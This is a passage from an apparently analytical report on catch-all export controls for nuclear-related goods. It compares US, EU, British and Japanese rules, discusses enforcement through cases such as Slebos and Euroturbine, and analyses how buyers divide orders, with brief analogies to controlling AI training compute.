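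This order has at least three of the warning signs on BIS's list. A coffee plant has no obvious use for fluorine-resistant seals. Uranium enrichment plants do, because they handle a corrosive compound of uranium and fluorine. BIS's example of such a mismatch is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The list also includes refusing routine installation and naming a freight forwarder as the final destination. None of these signs proves anything, but together they oblige the manufacturer to ask questions.

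It asks who will use the pumps and where, what gases they will handle, and why the buyer doesn't want them installed. A week later the trading firm replies that the real user is a state materials institute, that the seals are a precaution and that the gases are confidential. The reply makes the order more suspicious, because the buyer has now given two different accounts of the user. A British exporter would see other warning signs in the reply, because the British guidance mentions unconvincing explanations, excessive confidentiality and government research bodies.

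The manufacturer now pauses the sale. It accepts no payment, sends no sample pump or spare seals, and keeps a record of its questions and the answers. BIS tells exporters who still have concerns either to refrain from the transaction or to submit all the relevant information and wait. The manufacturer wants the order, so it applies for a licence and includes the awkward emails.

Officials might discover that the institute makes solar cells and cleans its coating chambers with fluorine gases, which would explain the seals. They could then grant a licence on condition that the manufacturer's own engineers install the pumps. The twelve pumps would ship some months late, to a named user at an address that officials had checked. If officials found a link to a weapons programme instead, they would refuse the licence and the manufacturer would lose the sale.

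If the trading firm had written that the institute separated uranium isotopes, the manufacturer would have needed a licence even without any sign of a bomb. Sellers elsewhere would face different duties over the same twelve pumps, if no authority had contacted them:

| Seller's country | Seller has only grounds for suspecting a weapons use | Seller is aware that the pumps are intended for weapons |
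|---|---|---|
| United States | Should resolve the warning signs; needs a licence if aware of a high probability | Needs a licence |
| Austria | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Germany | No duty under Article 4 | Must notify the authority, which decides |
| Britain | May not export unless reasonable enquiries satisfy it that there is no such use | Must notify the government, which decides |

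### Ignorance, avoidance and honest error

In a variant of this case, the buyer is a real coffee company with a factory and a long trading record. It orders two standard pumps, accepts installation and pays in the usual way. A year later it secretly trucks them to a bomb workshop. The manufacturer saw no warning signs and had no duty to look for any, so it needed no licence under the American nuclear rule. It would have had nothing to report in Austria or Britain either.

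This is the most serious limit of controls that depend on what the exporter knows. A patient buyer with a plausible company can get unlisted goods from an honest seller, and only a government with better information can stop the sale, by sending the seller a notice. A similar clause for AI training would have less of this problem when it applied to the developer, who knows its own plans. But a company that rents out computing power would be in much the same position as the pump maker.

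Suppose the manufacturer's owner dislikes losing orders and tells the sales staff to stop customers from discussing what the pumps are for. BIS gives a nearly identical instruction as an example of "self-blinding". It doesn't protect the company, because officials can infer knowledge from the avoidance, and they usually treat such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. An exporter with an unremarkable order doesn't have to check the buyer's story, but it may not block information it would normally receive.

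European law is less explicit, as Article 4(2) does not mention wilful avoidance. For surveillance technology, the regulation refers to an exporter who is aware "according to its due diligence findings", but for nuclear-related goods it uses only the word "aware". According to its preamble, exporters are expected to screen their transactions. A national court might well decide that an owner who refused to look was still aware, but the text does not settle the question. The suspicion standard handles this case better, since the emails the owner refused to read would be grounds for suspicion.

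Suppose instead that the manufacturer makes an honest error. It asks all the right questions, and the trading firm sends factory drawings, a letter from the coffee company and the number of an engineer who can discuss corrosion in detail. All of it is fake. The manufacturer decides that the warning signs have an innocent explanation and ships the pumps. The American guidance allows this, and a manufacturer that mistakenly believes the buyer is harmless does not have knowledge that the buyer is dangerous. The British order leads to the same result, provided that the manufacturer made all the enquiries one could reasonably expect. A Japanese company would have less room for error if the user were on the End User List, because the harmless use would have to be evident.

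An employee may also know something that the company's owner doesn't, as when a sales engineer reads a message that mentions uranium and never passes it on. BIS warns that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and that a company without procedures for passing such information to senior staff may be blinding itself.

Authorities are less forgiving when an exporter is mistaken about the goods themselves. METI describes a Japanese exporter that relied on a manufacturer's certificate saying the goods were not on the control list. The certificate was wrong, and METI presents the case as a violation because exporters are responsible for classifying what they ship. That seems fair, since specifications are easier to check than a buyer's intentions.

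### Vague standards and small firms

Exporters complain that these standards are too vague to follow. After BIS charged Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, Export Law Blog objected that the definition of knowledge doesn't settle when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. The agency's guidance partly answers this by saying that an employee's knowledge "can be" attributed to the firm. But BIS also states that the guidance neither changes nor interprets the regulations, so an exporter who follows it still has no guarantee of complying with them.

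The warning signs are vague as well. They include being new to the business, paying cash and not being able to name a delivery date, all of which are true of plenty of honest customers. The 2004 proposal would have expanded the list from 12 signs to 23, and the commenters wanted BIS to revise or drop a dozen of them. Some said BIS was adding signs without explaining when each one applied. The list now has 29 numbered entries, one of which BIS suspended until November 2026. Many of the additions concern advanced chips and supercomputers, so a pump maker still works mainly from the older, general signs.

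Small firms feel the uncertainty most because they rarely have a lawyer or a compliance department. BIS figures suggest that they make up much of the group affected. In 2003, 149 businesses applied for licences that depend on what the exporter knows about the end use or end user. BIS could rule out only 43 as too large, which left 106 that might be small businesses. Its limits of 1,500 employees and $28.5 million in sales were generous, so the true number of small businesses was probably lower.

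BIS replied that the cost was minor. It pointed to telephone advice lines in California and Washington, an email address for questions, written advisory opinions and training seminars costing $75 to $350. This reply is only partly convincing, because it leaves out the hours that a forty-person company spends investigating a customer and the orders the company loses while it waits. On the other hand, 149 applicants in a year is a tiny fraction of American exporters. Most companies never receive an order that requires this kind of licence, although they still have to watch for one.

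BIS's 2004 proposal also offered exporters a way to get certainty. Before shipping, an exporter could report its warning signs and how it had resolved them. If BIS agreed, or told the exporter that it would not respond, the exporter would be safe from penalties over those signs. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days, but it could reply that it needed longer. The exporter could not apply for a licence while it waited, and the protection would not cover an exporter that was actually aware of a prohibited use. Commenters predicted that few firms would use the process, and some thought a licence application would be simpler and probably faster. BIS dropped the idea when it withdrew the proposal.

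BIS also dropped a more useful part of the proposal, a sentence telling exporters that it expected an inquiry "reasonable for a party in your circumstances". Under that standard, a company that builds special equipment for an industry it knows well would have had to investigate more thoroughly than a distributor selling standard parts. The sentence would have answered much of the complaint from small firms, but the current guidance doesn't contain it. The EU regulation comes closer. Its preamble calls for compliance programmes that take account of a company's size and resources, and rejects a single model for all companies.

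Other governments also help exporters. METI has made introductory videos for small and medium-sized companies. *UK strategic export controls* lists two British online services, one that advises exporters on particular end users and one that helps them classify their goods. According to *End user advisory service* (2023), exporters who know or suspect a weapons use must still notify the government, whatever the end-user service has told them.

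Stewart and Bauer (2015), in *Dual use export controls*, a study for the European Parliament, found that only some EU member states helped exporters work out whether their goods needed a licence, and only some published target times for decisions. A coordination group of national officials had agreed on how to read unclear parts of the earlier regulation, but had not shared its interpretations with exporters. Stewart and Bauer warned that differences in licensing could distort competition between companies in different member states. The EU responded in the 2021 regulation with a commitment to more guidance, particularly for small firms, but member states can still differ on whether exporters must act on suspicion alone.

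Longer control lists would be clearer, but Britain kept its lists short to limit the burden on exporters, according to *The Operation of the WMD End-Use Control*, older guidance from its trade department, the DTI. Under a catch-all control, the forty-person company has to stop only for orders that look wrong. If it can't tell whether an order looks wrong, it can apply for a licence and let officials decide.

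## How catch-all controls are enforced

An exporter that ships an unlisted pump without the licence it needs has broken the law, but once the pump is gone, the paperwork looks ordinary. Before a court can punish the exporter, an official has to notice the sale and investigators have to reconstruct it. In *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, a study of European enforcement for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bauer and Bromley (2019) found that catch-all cases are rare.

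Prosecutions for illegal exports of any kind are uncommon. In 2019, several EU member states had little or no experience with them. Germany, the EU's largest exporter, generally had fewer than a hundred criminal proceedings a year over export controls, including cases about weapons and listed goods.

### Why so few cases reach court

Customs services are usually the first to discover an illegal export, although their main work is collecting revenue and checking imports. Most consignments travel in sealed containers that no officer sees inside. Officers choose the few they inspect by risk profile, based on factors such as the goods, the route, the recipient and whether the exporter has been refused a licence before. Because officers seldom find illegal exports, looking for them gets low priority and staff gain little experience of it, which makes further discoveries even less likely.

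Customs officers find it harder to spot unlisted goods that need a licence than listed ones, because testing the goods doesn't settle the question. A laboratory test can't show whether a crate of rubber seals needs a licence, for example. The officer has to know something about the buyer, and that information usually comes from the licensing authority, an intelligence service or another government.

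Spanish authorities began to investigate the company Fluval because it was applying for fewer export licences than before. In January 2013 police arrested two people and accused them of using front companies in the United Arab Emirates to send valves to Iran.

Officials can also step in too early. If they stop a shipment at the airport in a country that doesn't punish attempts, the exporter may have committed no offence. They could let the goods leave and track them, but that is risky and takes resources that smaller states may not have. Germany and Britain avoid this problem by making attempts a crime. In the Netherlands, submitting an export declaration for an illegal transaction is already an offence.

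In a catch-all case, the prosecutor may also have to link the goods to a weapons programme, and the evidence for that is in the country that runs the programme. Bauer and Bromley consider it virtually impossible to obtain evidence from such a state. An AI regulator investigating a developer in its own country would have an easier time, because a search warrant could reach the developer's staff, computers and records.

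The prosecutor must also explain to judges, who have probably never seen a case like it, why a product that is legal to sell to one customer is illegal to sell to another. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany have responded by building specialised teams of investigators or prosecutors, but most member states have too few cases to justify such a team.

### Strict liability and proof of awareness

European countries differ in how much a prosecutor must prove about the exporter's state of mind. Some have strict liability offences, for which the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the suspect knew about the controls. Britain has one, but prosecutors must bring a case within six months of the offence, which leaves little time to trace a sale through several countries. Dutch law requires intent to carry out the act, though not intent to break the law. In Sweden, the prosecutor may have to show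 that the suspect knew the export was subject to controls.

Strict liability is of limited help in enforcing catch-all controls. A prosecutor who relies on the duty to notify in Article 4(2) of the EU regulation still has to prove that the exporter was aware of the prohibited use, even in a country where ignorance of the law is no excuse.

A government notice makes this much simpler, because once the authority has told the exporter that a sale needs a licence, the main questions are whether the exporter received the notice and whether it shipped the goods anyway. But authorities have sometimes been unable to prove that the notice arrived. The wording of a letter may also be too imprecise to serve as evidence, or the prosecutor may be unable to show that a particular person in the company had read it. Bauer and Bromley advise licensing officials to remember that their letters, telephone calls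 and training records may be used in court.

Relying on intelligence also makes prosecution harder. Intelligence services often supply the first tip, but they want to protect their sources and may prefer to watch a supplier or secretly disrupt its deals rather than see it on trial. If the tip came from a foreign service, that service may have forbidden anyone to pass it on. The defendant has a right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights and can't easily answer evidence given in secret.

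Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain all accept some intelligence as evidence, although Dutch prosecutors must support it with other evidence and British courts may need special procedures. Germany allows intercepted telephone calls in court, but Britain does not. A partial solution to these limits is to give a few customs officers security clearance, so that they can read the intelligence and then look for the same facts in invoices and freight papers. This works well for proving that a shipment took place, but is less useful if the only proof of the end use is a secret report from inside the buyer's country.

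The same conflict affects the notice. A letter that names the suspected programme and explains the suspicion would be good evidence in a later prosecution, but it might reveal the source to a company that is friendly with the buyer. A vague letter protects the source but is easier for the defence to challenge.

### Henk Slebos and the misaddressed notice

Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer, had been a friend of A. Q. Khan since they studied metallurgy together in Delft in the 1960s. He began supplying Khan's centrifuge project in the 1970s. According to *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper 2007), a report by a researcher at a Dutch campaign group against the arms trade, Dutch officials had known of his contacts with Khan since the 1970s. The officials investigated the exports that led to his main trial only after requests from Germany and the United States.

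On 16 December 2005 the district court in Alkmaar convicted Slebos, two of his companies and a former employee. The charges concerned five exports between 1999 and 2002. *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper 2005) reported that the court convicted all the defendants for all five exports, but the court's judgment against the employee (Rechtbank Alkmaar 2005) contradicts this, at least for him.

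| Goods | Date of export | Source of the licence requirement | Verdict on the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 104 pieces of graphite | July 1999 | Control list | Acquitted, no proof that he was involved |
| 6 pressure gauges | August 1999 | Control list | Convicted |
| 9,000 O-rings | Between August 2001 and July 2002 | Catch-all notice | Convicted |
| 27 bearings | February to July 2002 | Catch-all notice | Acquitted, notice not in force |
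| 20 kg of triethanolamine, a chemical | July to October 2002 | Control list | Convicted |

The two catch-all charges had opposite outcomes because of differences in how the government's notices were delivered. The first charge concerned O-rings, which are rubber sealing rings. In August 2001 an economic investigator working on another inquiry learned by chance that thousands of them were at a freight company, waiting to be shipped to the Institute of Industrial Automation in Pakistan, which had links to Khan's laboratories. The Ministry of Economic Affairs faxed a notice to Slebos's company the next day and sent a letter four days later. Investigators later found the fax in that company's files.

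The freight company returned the rings. The employee told the court that Slebos had said they could be thrown away, so he had taken them as his own property. He argued that the notice therefore no longer applied. The court didn't believe him. He had written "DELIVERED" and "BELGRADO" next to the order on a list, and his passport showed that he had travelled to Yugoslavia that winter. He had also told investigators that he drove company goods to Serbia so that his brother could send them on from Belgrade.

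The freight company had held 11,000 rings, but the notice mentioned 9,000, so the court convicted the employee over 9,000. Prosecutors had also alleged that the rings would or could contribute to weapons, but the court left this out of its finding of guilt. It was enough that the minister had required a licence and that the employee had deliberately exported the rings without one. The court described the rings as normally quite harmless. With a valid notice, then, the prosecution didn't have to prove what anyone in Pakistan did with them.

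The second notice, dated 12 December 2001, covered several types of bearing. The ministry put the wrong address on it and didn't send it by registered post. Under Dutch administrative law, a decision takes effect only when the authority has made it known to the person concerned, and the sender bears the risk that an unregistered letter will not arrive. One copy in the file carried a handwritten note that the ministry had sent it on 8 January 2002. The ministry also faxed a copy to the employee, but only in November 2002, months after the last bearings had left. The court held that the notice had not been in force when the company shipped the bearings, so no licence requirement existed and the employee had committed no offence.

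Lewis (2006), in *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms*, gives a more dramatic account of this acquittal, drawing on the journalist Mark Hibbs. He wrote that Slebos had sent Pakistan 10,000 unfinished centrifuge bearings in 2001, and that the court acquitted Slebos because the government had not promptly told him that a catch-all control prohibited the sale.

That account probably treats two events as one. The charges Slijper lists against Slebos include only a few dozen bearings, which fits the 27 in the employee's judgment. Slijper dates a shipment of the tiny steel balls to 29 March 2001, more than eight months before the ministry wrote its notice about bearings. In the passage Lewis quotes, Hibbs also refers to the thousands of balls as "other" balls that the court did not mention. The notice did fail, but the prosecution seems to have lost on 27 bearings because of it, not 10,000. The larger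 shipment, if it happened as reported, apparently never came before the court.

The judgment also casts doubt on the report that the court convicted Slebos on all five counts. The graphite evidence may have been stronger against him than against his employee. But the bearings notice was addressed to his company, and since it never took effect, it probably did not bind him either.

Slebos received twelve months in prison, eight of them suspended. The court fined him €100,000 and his companies €97,500, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which also reported that prosecutors had asked for eighteen months. The employee received 180 hours of community service, a €5,000 fine and a suspended prison sentence of three months. Slebos appealed, and on 30 January 2009 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sentenced him to eighteen months, six of them suspended, and €135,000 in fines, according to Stop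 Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009). This raised the time he had to serve from four months to twelve. The appeal ruling came more than seven years after the O-rings had been sent back.

The involvement of intelligence officers also put the prosecution at risk. When investigators searched Slebos's office and his bank safe in April 2004, two officers of the Dutch intelligence service took part without the investigating judge's permission. One went through binders looking for freight documents. Rechtbank Alkmaar ruled that their presence was unlawful and called the misunderstanding behind it shameful. It let the prosecution of the employee continue because it found no deliberate attempt to deny him a fair trial. It kept the evidence because the premises weren't the employee's, a reason that would not have applied to Slebos.

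### Euroturbine and the legality of a notice

In the Euroturbine case, the notice arrived, but the defendants challenged its legality. Euroturbine was a Dutch supplier of gas turbines that depended on Iran for much of its income. The Dutch government refused its applications for licences to export turbine parts there, and on 10 February 2009 also sent it a catch-all notice. The government acted on intelligence that Iran's energy ministry and associated companies were involved in activities that could contribute to the spread of weapons.

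Bauer and Bromley report that the company then used a network of shell companies in Bahrain, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to get its goods to Iran. The goods included compressors, ovens, moulds, turbine blades and control panels. The Dutch intelligence service told the country's fiscal investigators about Iran's purchases, and police arrested the director and two others in 2010.

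The trial began eight years later. Investigators had needed help from several countries to follow the transactions, and the charges had grown to include money laundering and tax fraud as well as unlicensed exports. The prosecution also accused the defendants of knowing that goods apparently bound for a permitted European country were really for a user in Iran, and failing to tell the authorities.

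The defendants argued that the catch-all control had no proper legal basis and that the government had applied it wrongly. The court rejected both arguments and convicted them on 18 February 2019. The judgment was useful to the authorities because it showed that a notice based on intelligence could survive a challenge. However, it was a single district court judgment, and it came ten years after the notice.

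The court fined Euroturbine €500,000 and its Bahraini affiliate €350,000. Prosecutors had asked for prison sentences of up to three years. The director received twelve months, eleven suspended, and 240 hours of community service. Accounts differ on the other two sentences. Bauer and Bromley write that two employees each received eight months, seven suspended, and 180 hours of community service. According to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, one person received eight months, seven suspended, and 200 hours, while an employee received 180 hours and no prison sentence. Fox Business' *Dutch company fined for exporting turbine parts to Iran* describes the two as an indirect shareholder and an employee. On any of these accounts, nobody had more than a month to serve.

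### Warnings by telephone

German courts have been less strict about the form a warning must take. Between 2010 and 2011, two German companies supplied valves to the Iranian firm that was building the heavy-water reactor at Arak. Such reactors can produce plutonium, and the firm was under an EU embargo. The companies declared that the valves were going to Turkey and Azerbaijan.

The German licensing office had sent the main defendant general letters and telephoned him about Iran's attempts to buy equipment. It warned him that even unlisted goods might need a licence. He replied that he had received no relevant enquiries, although he had already signed supply contracts. The office believed him and never sent a formal notice.

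At the trial, the defendants argued that nobody had told them the exports were unauthorised, because they had received no formal letter. The trial court sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and a €250,000 fine. The man who had received the warnings got a €106,000 fine and three years in prison, which Bauer and Bromley say was suspended. In October 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that the letters and calls had been enough to inform the exporter that an embargoed buyer might approach him.

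The Dutch and German courts were answering different questions. In Alkmaar, the notice itself created the licence requirement, so without a valid notice there was no requirement to break. In Germany, the embargo already prohibited the sale, and the warnings mattered because they showed what the exporter knew. The German ruling therefore doesn't show that a telephone call would have been enough to sustain the Dutch bearings charge. A government that relies on notices to control unlisted goods can't count on that ruling if it delivers a notice badly.

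The same buyer also obtained valves from India through a company in Turkey. Indian authorities investigated and concluded that the Indian supplier had broken no law, because it didn't know the valves would go on to Iran. Like the honest pump maker whose customer lies, the supplier could not have been convicted however strictly the law was enforced.

### Penalties and deterrence

The maximum penalties for illegal exports vary widely within the EU. In 2019, France allowed up to 30 years in prison and Germany up to 15 for deliberate violations. Cyprus allowed up to three, and Slovakia had no prison sentences for these offences. Governments may have changed these limits since. The EU requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but leaves each member state to decide what that means.

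Exporters who violate the controls often face penalties well below the maximum sentence. In Britain, most violations lead only to a warning letter, often for a missing or incomplete document. Customs can settle more serious cases with a fine, and prosecutors take only the worst to court. Spanish courts set sentences for smuggling partly by the value of the goods, which is a poor measure of the harm a nuclear export could do, because an inexpensive part such as an O-ring may be essential to a centrifuge plant.

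Someone who exports for money can compare the likely fine with the likely profit. Britain's strict liability offence, for example, carried a fine of up to three times the retail value of the goods and up to six months in prison. For an exporter who makes a profit of 30 per cent of the retail value and worries only about the fine, even the maximum fine would outweigh the profit only if the chance of conviction were above one in ten. Convictions seem to be rare, so the actual chance may be lower than that.

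Slebos made roughly this calculation. In 1980 a Dutch official warned him about three suspicious transactions. He testified that he had understood he might be fined but had continued because he was short of money. In 1983 customs caught him exporting an American oscilloscope without a licence. He was sentenced to a year in prison. An appeal court reduced this to a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of about €9,000, partly because nobody had proved that the instrument was for nuclear work. Slijper reports that Slebos continued to supply Pakistan while the case was under way.

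This is good evidence that mild penalties didn't stop one determined man. It is much weaker evidence about severe penalties, which he didn't face until 2009. In 1998 a court sentenced a German supplier in the same trade, the director of TEAM Industries, to 45 months in prison for exporting unfinished centrifuge parts. Three years later, German authorities asked the Dutch for help with an inquiry into bearing balls that the same company had allegedly sent to Pakistan. This was only an allegation, but it gives some reason to doubt that the prison sentence stopped the company's exports.

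Ordinary manufacturers were easier to discourage than Slebos, who had built his business on Pakistan and had much more to lose by stopping. After the Dutch government warned Philips about him, it would sell him oscilloscopes only with the ministry's approval. Other suppliers cancelled his orders after similar warnings. These companies had reputations to protect and plenty of other customers, so a conversation with an official was enough.

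Taking away the profit may deter illegal exports more than a short prison sentence does. Bauer and Bromley cite the arms manufacturer Sig Sauer, whose German and American executives received suspended sentences in 2019 over pistols that had reached Colombia. The company had to pay more than €18.5 million, an unusually large sum for a European export case. They suggest this might deter others, but nobody has yet shown that it did. They also argue that heavy fines and public exposure can be as effective as prison. That seems plausible for a manufacturer like Philips, but less so for a middleman with several shell companies.

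### What convictions leave out

A catch-all control can work without leading to a prosecution, so a count of convictions misses some of its successes. In 1998 Dutch officials held up equipment that Slebos was trying to send to Pakistan. He had sold part of it, a compressor, to another Dutch company, which said it was for a steel mill in Karachi. Officials believed it was suitable for Pakistan's missile programme. They refused the licence in May 1999, and the company challenged the refusal in court until it lost in October 2003.

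Abandoned sales are even less visible. In 2004 Slebos allegedly tried to buy aluminium tubing in Russia for Pakistan through a Swiss agent and Dubai. The Dutch authorities tipped off the Swiss, who alerted the Russian supplier, and the supplier cancelled the deal. Because the tubing would never have entered the Netherlands, the Dutch had no legal means to prosecute him. Companies presumably also turn down suspicious orders without telling anyone, leaving no public record.

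Stopping a sale doesn't always keep the goods from the buyer, either. In 1981, long before the Netherlands had a catch-all control, Slebos tried to order two steel half-spheres that could have served as parts of a nuclear bomb. Officials thought a prosecution was unlikely to succeed, so they concentrated on persuading manufacturers to refuse him, and the manufacturers did. According to a Dutch newspaper that Slijper cites, a Turkish associate of Slebos got the half-spheres to Pakistan anyway.

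Undetected exports are the largest unknown. One investigator thought that Slebos had been sending about one shipment a week to Pakistan since the early 1990s, or some 300 in six years. Slijper estimates that the Dutch government issued perhaps fifteen catch-all notices against him over six years. Many of the other shipments may have been harmless, since they included everyday items such as tools, wire and lubricants. Some officials suspected that he bought these in bulk to hide the few parts that mattered, and nobody outside the network could tell which shipments contained those parts.

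Customs can also miss listed goods, even though officials have a description to check them against. Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies sent Syria 24 consignments of chemicals, including 168 tonnes of isopropanol for which they had no licences. Isopropanol has many ordinary uses but is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. An internal audit later found that Belgian customs had skipped several of the physical checks it should have made. A small shipment of unlisted goods, such as a box of bearings, should be even easier to miss.

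The Netherlands issued 22 catch-all notices between 1996 and 2004, and about two-thirds of them seem to have concerned Slebos. Slijper argues that a notice often amounts to a refusal, because the government sends one only when it already suspects the buyer. But an exporter that receives a notice may still apply for a licence and get it, give up the sale, or evade the control, as Slebos's employee did by putting the goods in a car. The number of notices therefore doesn't show how many sales the controls stopped. It does show that the Dutch used the power narrowly, since only about seven notices in nine years were unrelated to Slebos, whom the government had been watching since the 1970s.

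## How catch-all controls cope with divided orders

A buyer can hide important parts among bulk orders, as Slebos may have done. A buyer can also use order-splitting, which means dividing a purchase among shipments, suppliers, components or countries so that no part reveals the whole purchase or subjects it to export controls.

A catch-all clause has no minimum quantity, so splitting an order into smaller ones doesn't remove the need for a licence. If a hundred pumps for a bomb workshop need a licence, so does one pump. But the clause only works if somebody knows or suspects what the pump is for, and a supplier who sees an order for one pump has much less evidence of its purpose than a supplier who sees an order for a hundred.

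The control lists have their own rules against some kinds of division. The last two rows of this table cover a separate problem, in which nothing is divided and the question is whether the goods reach a control parameter.

| What happens | Main rules against it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Division by quantity | Yearly limits in the trigger list; American ban on splitting low-value orders; catch-all clause | The limits and the ban cover only some listed goods |
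| Division by component | General notes 3 and 4 of the dual-use list; catch-all clause | Suppliers have no agreed definition of a component part |
| Division by supplier | Catch-all clause, helped by shared refusals | Each supplier sees only its own order |
| Division by country | Consent to re-export, for listed goods; catch-all clause | Some countries may have no such controls |
| Goods really are just below a parameter | Catch-all clause | Somebody needs evidence of the end use |
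| Seller misdescribes listed goods as below it | The control list itself | Somebody has to measure the goods |

### Adding up small shipments

A rule that exempts small quantities needs a way to add them up, and for nuclear material the trigger list uses yearly totals for each recipient country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) exempts exports to a country that total less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium, a tonne of depleted uranium or a tonne of thorium in a calendar year. The limit for plutonium and enriched uranium is 50 effective grams, a unit in which less enriched uranium counts for less. Deuterium for reactors has a yearly limit of 200 kilograms, the amount in about a tonne of heavy water. The same limits appear in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), which reproduces an earlier text of the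 guidelines.

The total is counted per recipient country, so a buyer can't get a new allowance by opening a second company in the same country. But the guidelines don't specify whether suppliers in different countries must add their exports together. Each government decides its own licence applications, so it probably counts only what its own exporters send.

A very low threshold can serve the same purpose as an aggregation rule. The trigger list covers graphite pure enough for a reactor in quantities above one kilogram, with no yearly total. A graphite reactor needs tonnes of the material, so a buyer who divided the order to stay under the threshold would have to arrange thousands of parcels without anyone noticing.

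Under a licence exception in section 740.3 of the US export regulations, available on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, companies can ship certain listed goods to many countries without a licence if the order is worth no more than the limit the control list gives for that entry. Exporters may not split an order to get under the limit, or present one order as several. If the limit for a type of valve were $5,000 (an invented figure), an exporter couldn't send a $12,000 order as three orders of $4,000, but it could send a genuine $5,000 order in two boxes because the whole order is within the limit.

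The rule also sets a yearly cap of twelve times the limit, or $60,000 in this example, on goods of one classification going to the same recipient. The cap applies to the final recipient even if the goods pass through several intermediaries. A buyer could therefore receive a full $5,000 order every month, but only if the orders are genuinely separate. The rule forbids exporters and recipients, acting together or separately, to "structure or adjust" orders to fit the limit. Proving that twelve monthly orders were one large order would presumably require evidence such as an email or a witness's testimony.

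The value limit applies separately to each entry on the control list. A single order can include $5,000 of valves and $5,000 of gauges from another entry and still qualify for the exception. The limit therefore does little to stop a buyer who needs small quantities of many different items.

The yearly limits and the American ban do not help with unlisted goods, because these goods have no small-order exemption to exploit by dividing an order. But a government can create such an exemption by accident if its notice names a quantity, as the Dutch notice about Slebos's rubber rings did. A notice covering all goods of that type for that buyer would be safer. Drafters of a compute trigger would likewise have to decide whether to add up separate training runs.

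### Components and whole machines

The general notes to the dual-use list cover both components of listed items and listed components inside unlisted machines. Note 3 deals with the second case. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, selling such a machine shouldn't defeat the controls if the listed component is its principal element and could feasibly be removed or used for something else. Suppose a manufacturer builds a listed frequency changer into an unlisted textile machine. Officials would weigh the component's quantity and value and the know-how involved. If the frequency changer accounts for most of the machine's price and can be removed by undoing a few bolts, they should treat the sale as an export of a frequency changer.

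Note 4 covers the opposite case, in which a listed machine is exported in pieces, and is much weaker. It says that the controls "should not be defeated by the transfer of component parts", but each government commits only to take what action it can and to keep looking for a workable definition of component parts. The trigger list has had an almost identical note since at least 2016, and the suppliers were still looking for a definition in the 2023 text.

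A lathe consists of motors, bearings, castings, screws and a controller, most of which are also used in other machines. A definition that covered all of these parts would also restrict the large volume of ordinary trade that the control parameters are meant to exclude. If it covered only parts unique to the listed lathe, it would miss most of what a competent workshop needs to build one. The catch-all clause avoids this problem because it depends on what the buyer will do with a part, not on which machine the part belongs to.

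### Suppliers who see one order each

No control list forbids buying from several suppliers, which is what most sensible companies do. The only protection for unlisted goods is that each supplier has the same duty under the catch-all clause. How well this works depends on what each supplier can see.

*Case Study* (Leahy and Stricker, 2018) describes a family with small trading companies in Connecticut who, in 2013, wanted a dozen hybrid couplers, which are radio components, for Pakistan's space agency. The couplers were not on any control list, but exporting them to that buyer required a licence. The family asked several suppliers, and one in Wyoming refused because it could not export the goods. A distributor in Massachusetts offered to sell them and copied in the manufacturer, which wrote that it suspected the couplers would be exported after "several fairly recent inquiries for the same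 part, in the same quantity". The family replied that the couplers would stay in the United States. The manufacturer then supplied eleven, warning that it was unlawful to export them without a licence, and the family sent them to Pakistan.

The manufacturer noticed the pattern because enquiries sent to different sellers had reached it. If the buyer had spread the order among rival makers, each would have seen only a single, unremarkable enquiry. The Wyoming refusal seems to have made no difference to the later sale. Leahy and Stricker blame the manufacturer for relying on the buyer's word. That seems right, because the manufacturer had already spotted the best evidence anyone in the chain was likely to get.

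Routing goods through a third country can hide their end use just as well. In July 2003 Nakano, a Tokyo trading company, exported vacuum pumps to a customer in Taiwan, and in 2007 IAEA inspectors found them at nuclear facilities in North Korea. According to Toki and Lieggi (2008), Nakano later admitted it had recognised that the pumps might be re-exported to North Korea. Prosecutors still brought no charges, because they couldn't prove that anyone at the company knew of the nuclear use. The Japanese trade ministry, METI, sent the company a stern warning.

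The NSG guidelines address this kind of detour for listed goods. Before a supplier approves a sale to a country that doesn't follow the guidelines, it should get an assurance that nobody will re-export the goods without the supplier's consent. The guidelines set no such condition for unlisted goods.

Routing goods through a third country protects an exporter much less when the government already knows who the real buyer is. Shinshu University's *違反に対する罰則* ("Penalties for violations"), a Japanese training document, lists three judgments in such cases from 2009 and 2011. The exporters had sent tank lorries and power shovels to North Korea and magnetic measuring devices to Myanmar, by way of South Korea, China and Malaysia. All three had ignored a government notice. The courts gave the company heads suspended prison sentences, and the government banned the companies from exporting anything for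 seven to sixteen months.

Bauer and Bromley report that both legal and illegal trade now involve more brokers, front companies and transit points, which make the real end user harder to identify. If so, suppliers will more often be in Nakano's position than in the position of the three exporters who had received a notice.

### What division does to the odds

Some invented figures show how much this loss of evidence could matter. Suppose a buyer wants a hundred unlisted pumps for a bomb workshop. If the buyer orders all hundred from one supplier, there is a 60 per cent chance that the supplier finds the order odd enough to refuse it, so the expected share of the pumps blocked is 60 per cent.

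The buyer instead asks ten suppliers, one after another, for ten pumps each. Each supplier sees little wrong with so small an order and has a 6 per cent chance of refusing it. The expected share of pumps blocked falls to 6 per cent, although each supplier has the same legal duty as the single supplier had.

Now suppose that the first refusal stops all the later orders. The third supplier then ships only if the first two accepted and it accepts too, which has a probability of 0.94³, or 83 per cent. Over all ten suppliers, the expected share delivered is

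(0.94 + 0.94² + … + 0.94¹⁰) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.72

so the expected share blocked is about 28 per cent. Sharing the refusal makes the control more than four times as effective as it was without sharing, but still less than half as effective as it was against the undivided order. The main reason is that in 54 per cent of cases none of the ten suppliers refuses, so there is no refusal to share.

Slow or patchy sharing recovers less:

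| Invented case | Expected share blocked |
|---|---|
| One supplier, 60% chance of refusal | 60% |
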